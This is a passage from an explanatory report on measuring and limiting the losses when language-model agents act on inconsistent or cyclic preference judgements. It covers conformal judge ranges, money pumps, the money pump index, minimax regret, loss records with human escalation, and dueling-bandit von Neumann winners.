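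Sheng and colleagues compared nine methods, and the width of the ranges also depended on the method. On about 200 answers to reading-comprehension questions, again with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the ranges averaged 2.54 points with one method and 3.90 with another, on a scale that spans only four points. The narrower ranges contained the human score 73% of the time, well below the 90% target, and the wider ones 99%. The midpoint of a range was often closer to the human score than the judge's original score was, so it can serve as a better single value.

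A range from one judge can mislead if another judge would have given a different one. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the ranges of several judges by averaging their lower ends and their upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have been reliable. It then widens or narrows the combined range using a separate set of human scores, to restore the coverage guarantee. If two equally reliable judges give ranges of 2–3 and 4–5, the average before this adjustment is 3–4. Keeping every score in either range would instead give 2–5, and keeping only the scores in both would leave none.

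All these methods bound a judge's disagreement with human scores. They do not give prices at which anyone would buy or sell, and they do not check whether a judge's answers are consistent with each other. The guarantee is also weaker when comparing two summaries. If each summary's set contains the human score 90% of the time, both sets do so at least 80% of the time for pairs drawn at random, but this rate may be lower among pairs whose sets do not overlap. A developer could apply the same approach to prices using a sample of what people paid, but the ranges would describe what buyers pay, not the model's preferences.

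### What to do when ranges overlap

In tests by Ford and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's answers about hotels had a typical error of about 20% of the average price, or $110 at an average of $550 a night. Ranges wide enough to cover that error would leave many pairs of rooms undecided. Öztürk and colleagues analyse looser rules that decide more pairs by allowing some overlap, such as preferring an option if both ends of its range are higher. This rule would rank all three of their objects, but the ranking could be wrong, because the object at 13–15 might be worth 13 and the one at 11–14 might be worth 14.

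Forcing an answer doesn't remove the uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who must choose between two answers they cannot compare. They may choose differently when the same pair comes up again, and a system that learns from their choices will then treat them as irrational. Letting them answer "no preference" would avoid this, and would also show a developer where to ask another question or refer the choice to a person. If the choice cannot wait, the agent can pick the option with the smallest possible regret, a method the next section explains.

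The width of a range also depends on which questions the developer asked. If nobody had asked the model to compare rooms A and C directly, the other two answers could not contradict each other. The smallest margin needed to reconcile the answers would then be zero, and the model would look consistent. Yet with the same $15 margin, C would be worth $40–100 more than A, instead of $85–100. With a fixed margin, another question can narrow the ranges but cannot widen them, though it may reveal a contradiction that requires a larger margin. A range is therefore hard to interpret without the margin and the list of questions.

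A more serious problem arises if the agent treats overlapping options as interchangeable. With the three objects above, it could swap the one at 13–15 for the one at 11–14, and then that one for the one at 10–12. Neither swap is clearly bad, but the agent ends up with a clearly worse object than it started with.

A dealer can turn this into a money pump. Suppose the agent holds room C, and the dealer offers $35 to swap it for B. C is worth $30–45 more than B, so the offer falls within the range and is open, and the agent accepts. The dealer then offers $42 to swap B for A, which is also open because B is worth $40–55 more than A. The agent now has room A and $77. Because C is worth at least $85 more than A, the agent will pay $84 to get C back, which leaves it $7 poorer than when it started.

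The agent can avoid this by remembering every position it has held, including the money, and comparing the result of the second swap with each of them before accepting. Room A plus $77 is clearly worse than room C, so it should refuse. The dealer would have to offer at least $50 for the second swap, bringing the total to at least $85. The agent never pays more than $85 to return from A to C, so the dealer can no longer profit from the circle.

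This defence requires a record that lasts as long as the trading. A language model that handles each offer in a separate conversation has no record unless the surrounding software keeps one, and several copies of the model trading for the same owner would need to share it. Memory also makes the agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that once held C will refuse $42 to swap B for A, while one that started with B may accept, even though both have the same ranges. Someone who saw only the two choices could mistake this for another contradiction.

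An agent without memory can protect itself by refusing every open trade, but it will then miss some good ones. If it holds room A and can pay $45 to swap it for B, it will keep A, although B may be worth up to $55 more.

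## How can the loss from acting on contradictory judgements be tracked and limited?

When a model states its judgements as amounts of money, a developer can calculate the most that each choice could lose and keep a running total. When the model only says which option is better, there are no amounts to add up, so the developer has to measure the loss against a benchmark. Research on learning from pairwise comparisons provides a benchmark that exists even when the preferences form a cycle. Researchers have tried the benchmark approach on language models, but the evidence for the monetary approach comes from shoppers and simulated users.

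### Can the agent just refuse?

In the opening section's money pump, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a dollar for each of three swaps, from A to C to B and back to A. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the agent could look at the whole sequence before accepting any swap.

An agent that looks ahead stops this pump by backward induction, reasoning backwards from the last offer. If it holds B when that offer comes, it will pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A and three dollars less than it started with, while refusing would let it keep C. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts only the first offer and pays one dollar for something it wanted more.

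*Money Pump with Foresight* describes a money pump that works despite this reasoning because the dealer is persistent. Suppose the agent starts with A, and the dealer makes three offers whether or not the agent accepts them. Each offer is to swap what the agent holds for something it prefers, for a dollar. The agent will accept the last offer whatever it holds, and because it can foresee this, it will also accept the second. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave it with A, and refusing would leave it with B. It prefers A to B, so it accepts all three offers and pays three dollars to end up with A again.

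There is a difficulty with this argument. To work out what would follow a refusal, the agent must assume that it would act rationally after a move that its own reasoning rules out. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the difficulty with a pump in which backward induction always recommends a move that ends the trading. A dealer could set one up like this for an agent that holds A:

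1. The agent can pay a dollar to keep A, and the dealer leaves.
2. If it doesn't pay, it can swap A for B at no charge, and the dealer leaves.
3. If it refuses that too, it chooses between C and A at no charge.

At step 3 the agent would take C. At step 2 it is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At step 1 it is therefore choosing between ending up with B and paying a dollar to keep A, so it pays the dollar. It could have kept A without paying by refusing the swap at step 2 and choosing A at step 3.

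An agent could also resolve at the start to do that and stick to the plan. Gustafsson argues that this escape has its own problems. One is that at step 3 the agent must keep A although it prefers C, so its preferences no longer guide its choice. This matters for whether cyclic preferences can be rational, but a developer who only wants to protect the owner's money can rely on the record of past positions described in the previous section.

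The trades may not be a loss if whoever pays for them values the trades themselves. For example, a traveller who enjoys changing rooms may be happy to pay for three moves. When a model spends someone else's money, this defence is weak unless the owner of the money also values the trades.

A language model that answers each offer in a separate call resembles the short-sighted agent that philosophers find unrealistic. But a money pump also needs a dealer who knows the model's preferences and can keep trading with it. A more ordinary loss comes from picking the worse of two options, without anyone exploiting the mistake.

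### Putting a price on contradictory purchases

The money pump index measures how serious a contradiction is by the share of spending that a dealer could extract. Echenique and colleagues proposed it in 2011 for shoppers whose purchases contradict one another. Kader's *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives a worked example with three purchases of three goods. The table shows what each basket would have cost on each occasion, with bold marking the basket the shopper bought.

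| Occasion | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | **$11** | $8 | $15 |
| Second | $7 | **$9** | $8 |
| Third | $12 | $13 | **$15** |

On the first occasion, the shopper paid $11 for basket 1 when basket 2 cost $8, so having basket 1 instead of basket 2 must have been worth at least $3. On the second, the shopper paid $2 more for basket 2 than basket 1 would have cost. A dealer who sold the shopper both upgrades would collect $5, and the shopper would be back at the start. The index divides this by what the shopper spent on the two occasions:

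index of a cycle = Σ (amount spent − cost of the next basket at the same prices) / Σ amount spent.

Baskets 1 and 2 contradict each other, with an index of 5/20, or 0.25. Baskets 2 and 3 also contradict each other, with an index of 3/24, or 0.125. A longer cycle through all three has an index of 7/35, or 0.2. The average index is about 0.19 and the median is 0.2.

The average can mislead because it covers only the cycles that exist. Removing the mildest cycle would raise the average to 0.225, even though the purchases would contain fewer contradictions. The largest value is therefore also useful to someone worried about losses.

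Calculating the average exactly is impractical for long records, because 25 purchases can form more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Kader's method puts the purchases in random orders, takes a manageable set of cycles from each order, and corrects for short cycles turning up more often. In 26 weeks of grocery records from 494 households, 396 contradicted themselves, and their average index was about 6%. Using only cycles of up to four purchases gave almost the same figure.

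Apparently nobody has calculated this index for a language model. Researchers have used a related one, the purchase index that Andrews turns into a training penalty. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models were significantly more consistent than simulated shoppers who divided their budgets at random. Random choice is an easy standard to beat, and scores can fall when the prompt changes. Andrews cites work by Wen in which giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. A developer should therefore test an agent with the prompt it will use when it spends money.

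### The regret of a single choice

Regret measures the loss from a choice whether or not anyone exploits it:

regret = value of the best available option − value of the chosen option.

Cumulative regret is the total value an agent loses over a series of choices by not picking the best option each time. If an agent picks a room worth $10 less than the best one on each of five trips, its cumulative regret is $50.

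The calculation requires known values, but contradictory answers give only ranges. Under the minimax-regret rule, the agent works out the largest regret each option could lead to and chooses the option with the smallest. In the previous section, the model's answers about hotels implied that room C is worth $30–45 more than room B. Suppose C costs $38 more. If the agent chooses C and it is worth only $30 more, the agent has overpaid by $8. If the agent chooses B and C is worth $45 more, it has missed a gain of $7. The agent therefore chooses B, because its largest possible regret is $7 rather than $8.

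The rule does not need probabilities, which is useful when nobody knows how likely each value in the range is. But it can bring back the problem that the ranges were meant to solve. Suppose room A is also available and costs $50 less than B. The ranges put B at $40–55 above A, and C at $85–100 above A. Taking the rooms two at a time, the rule gives these results:

| Pair | Largest regret from the first | Largest regret from the second | Choice |
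|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | $5 | $10 | A |
| B or C | $7 | $8 | B |
| C or A | $3 | $12 | C |

These choices form a cycle and are open to a money pump, because the rule switches at the middle of each range. The agent would pay up to $92.50 to move from A to C, then accept $37.50 to move to B and $47.50 to move back to A, for a net loss of $7.50.

If all three rooms are available, the largest possible regrets are $12 for A, $10 for B and $8 for C, so the rule picks C. Adding room A has changed the agent's choice from B to C, even though the agent does not choose A.

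A developer can avoid the cycle by settling every open trade with one fixed set of values inside the ranges. The least-squares values from the opening section put B $50 above A and C $90 above A. With these values, the agent would choose C over B at an extra cost of $38, which raises the most it could regret from $7 to $8. The extra dollar of risk seems worth accepting because choices made this way cannot form a cycle.

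### Keeping a running record

A record of past choices can show how losses could add up. Suppose an agent books rooms for one traveller, using the same hotel answers and applying the minimax-regret rule to one pair at a time. It receives three offers, each on a separate trip.

| Offer | Choice | Answer relied on | Answers overridden | Most this choice can lose | Most lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
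| Swap B for C at $38 | Keep B | C is $30 above B | The other two, which imply $60 | $7 | $7 |
| Swap A for C at $88 | Take C | C is $100 above A | The other two, which imply $70 | $3 | $10 |
| Swap A for B at $50 | Keep A | B is $40 above A | The other two, which imply $70 | $5 | $12 |

Each choice relies on one answer and overrides the other two, and the agent relies on a different answer each time. This is clear only from the record of several decisions.

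The final total is $12, although the maximum losses for the separate choices add up to $15, because the three worst cases cannot all be true at once. For the first two choices to lose as much as possible, C must be worth $45 more than B but only $85 more than A. Then B is worth $40 more than A, and keeping A on the third trip loses nothing. The software should therefore find the single set of values that gives the largest total loss. Adding up the separate maximums would overstate the possible loss and send too many decisions to a person.

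The owner can set a limit on the total, say $10, and have the agent ask a person before going over it. Here the agent would ask about the third offer. The limit should reflect what asking costs, since spending $20 of someone's time to avoid a loss of at most $5 makes no sense.

The totals are reliable only if the true values lie inside the ranges. If the traveller actually values C at $150 more than A, refusing C at $110 loses $40, but the record will show no possible loss. Recording what happened afterwards, such as a complaint or a cancelled booking, can help catch such errors. This kind of record is a proposal built from standard parts, and apparently nobody has tested it on a language model.

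### Which question to ask

If the agent does ask a person, it should ask the question most likely to reduce the possible loss. Adam and Destercke, in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, illustrate one method with sandwiches scored for flavour and for cheapness:

| Sandwich | Flavour | Cheapness | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 9 |
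| Fish | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The program does not know how the customer weighs the two scores. Ham is the safest recommendation, because the most a customer could lose by not getting duck is 3 points, and that happens only if they care about nothing but flavour. The program then asks the customer to compare ham with duck, the option that could beat ham by the most. If the customer prefers duck, flavour must have at least 70% of the weight. Duck is the best sandwich at every weight in that range, so the program needs no further answers.

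A wrong answer can permanently rule out the customer's true preferences. If a customer who gives flavour 90% of the weight carelessly picks fish over duck, the program rules out any flavour weight above two thirds, whatever the customer answers later. The calculated regret will keep shrinking even though the real regret may grow.

To remedy this, Adam and Destercke give each answer a degree of confidence. An answer then makes some weights less plausible without ruling them out, and the program can measure how far the answers conflict. It stops when the conflict is too large, the possible regret is small enough, or it has used up its questions. These would also be sensible points for an agent to stop and call a person.

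In a test on simulated customers who answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise, the average real regret was 0.105 when the program treated every answer as certain and 0.044 when it used a confidence of 0.7. But the simulated customers' errors were random, and a language model that always leans towards the first option would make the same error repeatedly.

### What if no option is best?

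Regret is harder to define when only win rates are available. Researchers study this case as the dueling bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a program learns which option is best by trying them repeatedly. In the dueling version, it picks two options each time and learns only which one wins.

If one option beats all the others, it can serve as the benchmark. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, use the standard definition, in which the regret of comparing options i and j is

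½ [(P(best beats i) − ½) + (P(best beats j) − ½)].

If the best option beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, comparing B with C has a regret of 0.15, the average of the best option's margins over 50% (0.1 and 0.2). Comparing the best option with itself has zero regret, so a program's total regret stops growing once it finds the best option and compares it only with itself.

In a cycle, no option beats all the others. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) measures regret against whichever single option would have done best over the whole series. By this measure, always choosing A has a regret of 0.15 per round, because C beats it 65% of the time. Always choosing B has a regret of 0.10 per round, and always choosing C has a regret of 0.05. Over 1,000 rounds, even always choosing C leads to a total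 regret of 50.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, propose choosing at random, with probabilities set so that the choice has at least an even chance against every option. They call such a mixture a von Neumann winner and show that one always exists. With three options in a cycle, the weight of each is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%. Here the win rate is 5 points from 50% between B and C, 15 between C and A, and 10 between A and B, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 5:15:10, or 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

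| Opponent | From choosing A | From choosing B | From choosing C | Mixture's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 × 50% | 1/2 × 40% | 1/3 × 65% | 50% |
| B | 1/6 × 60% | 1/2 × 50% | 1/3 × 45% | 50% |
| C | 1/6 × 35% | 1/2 × 55% | 1/3 × 50% | 50% |

No option beats the mixture, so a program that follows it has no expected regret against any option. If one option beats all the others, the mixture consists of that option alone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that voting theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery.

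For the leaflet drafts in the section on rankings, the weights are 4/7 for A, 1/7 for B, 2/7 for C and nothing for D. B has the highest average win rate of the four but the smallest nonzero weight. Dudík and colleagues point out that adding identical copies of an option can change the winner by average win rate or by number of opponents beaten, while the von Neumann winner still does at least as well as every option. This helps when many options are near-copies, as drafts from one model often are.

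The guarantee applies to the average over many draws. The mixture above picks B half the time, even though A beats B 60% of the time. That is acceptable for an app that sends a different draft each day, but less so for a single decision that someone must justify. This kind of regret also counts wins without considering their size, so narrow and heavy losses count the same.

A program can approach the benchmark without knowing the win rates in advance. Dudík and colleagues analyse a method that runs two copies of a learning program against each other. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes a variant for cases where only a few options are good. The variant's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

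### Trials on language models

Most dueling-bandit work with language models assumes that the top options do not form a cycle. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) uses a model's own preferences to choose among its answers and concentrates comparisons on answers that could still be the best, but it fits Bradley–Terry scores, which cannot represent a cycle. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) looks for the best model for a task when some comparisons cost more than others. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats every other model, so no cycle forms at the top.

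Deb and colleagues tested their method on synthetic preferences and on preferences from language models. They wanted two runs with the same random seed but fresh answers to compare the same pairs in the same order, which would make a result easier to audit. But halving the permitted chance that the runs differ quadruples their upper limit on regret. Their proofs also assume a single underlying order, with win rates that do not depart too far from strong stochastic transitivity. The evidence in earlier sections is a reason to check these assumptions before relying on the limit.

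*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) allows for cycles in preferences. Its program draws 64 answers from a small Llama 3 model, has another model compare all 2,016 pairs, and calculates the von Neumann winner. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged the chosen answers against reference answers, with draws counted as half a win. The win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries. On two collections of general instructions, it rose from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8%.

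These gains are measured against a single unselected answer, so much of the improvement may come from having 64 answers to choose from. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the result can only be as good as the model that compares the answers. If that model's judgements differ from people's, people can prefer another answer to the mixture's.

Other researchers build the idea into training. In Nash learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that no other policy beats on average. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend this from one opponent to several in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, and report better results than earlier versions on instruction-following tests. Such training could reduce the loss from cycles, but these tests measure answer quality, not regret.

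### When every comparison fits and the rule is still bad

Every method so far calculates loss from the judgements themselves. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study how to learn how a person wants a decision rule to behave by asking about one case at a time. They prove that calculating loss from the judgements alone can miss a large loss, even when the judgements contain no contradiction.

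In their example, a rule must allocate two goods between two people, one of whom belongs to the respondent's family. The respondent gives a weight of, say, 90% to each person getting something and 10% to favouring family. Someone asks the respondent who should get the first good, without mentioning the second. The fair choice is whichever person will not get the second good. Flanigan and Si assume that the respondent weighs all the possibilities evenly, so the fairness reasons for choosing each person cancel out. That leaves only the family preference, so the respondent chooses the family member for the first good and, when asked separately, for the second.

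A model that learns from these answers can fit all of them perfectly, and it will give both goods to the family member. Under the respondent's own weights, that rule scores 0.1 and splitting the goods scores 0.95, so the rule's regret is 0.85. The worst possible rule, which gives both goods to the other person, has a regret of 0.95. As the weight on fairness approaches 100%, the learned rule's regret approaches that of the worst rule. More questions of the same kind would not help, because the answers don't reflect the fairness concern.

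In another example, the respondent wants one person to get slightly more than half of the goods. Every answer favours that person, so the learned rule gives that person everything.

How often this happens in practice depends on what people imagine when a question leaves out the other cases. Someone who assumes the other person will get the second good would answer differently from someone who weighs every possibility. The result is a theorem about people's answers, and Flanigan and Si did not test it on language models. They note that concerns like fairness can also produce cycles, in which case removing the contradiction would discard evidence of something the person cares about.

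Researchers have suggested asking people directly for their priorities, interpreting their comparisons in that light, and letting them say that they cannot decide. In interviews about who should receive a kidney, 18 of 20 participants showed some sign of indecision, such as arguing back and forth. In simulations, allowing "I can't decide" as an answer reduced the number of questions needed.

Losses from acting on contradictory judgements may not show up in an agent's running record if it lists only individual choices. An agency that uses a model to allocate homes should also record how many homes each group has received, and have a person review those totals even when no single decision looks doubtful.
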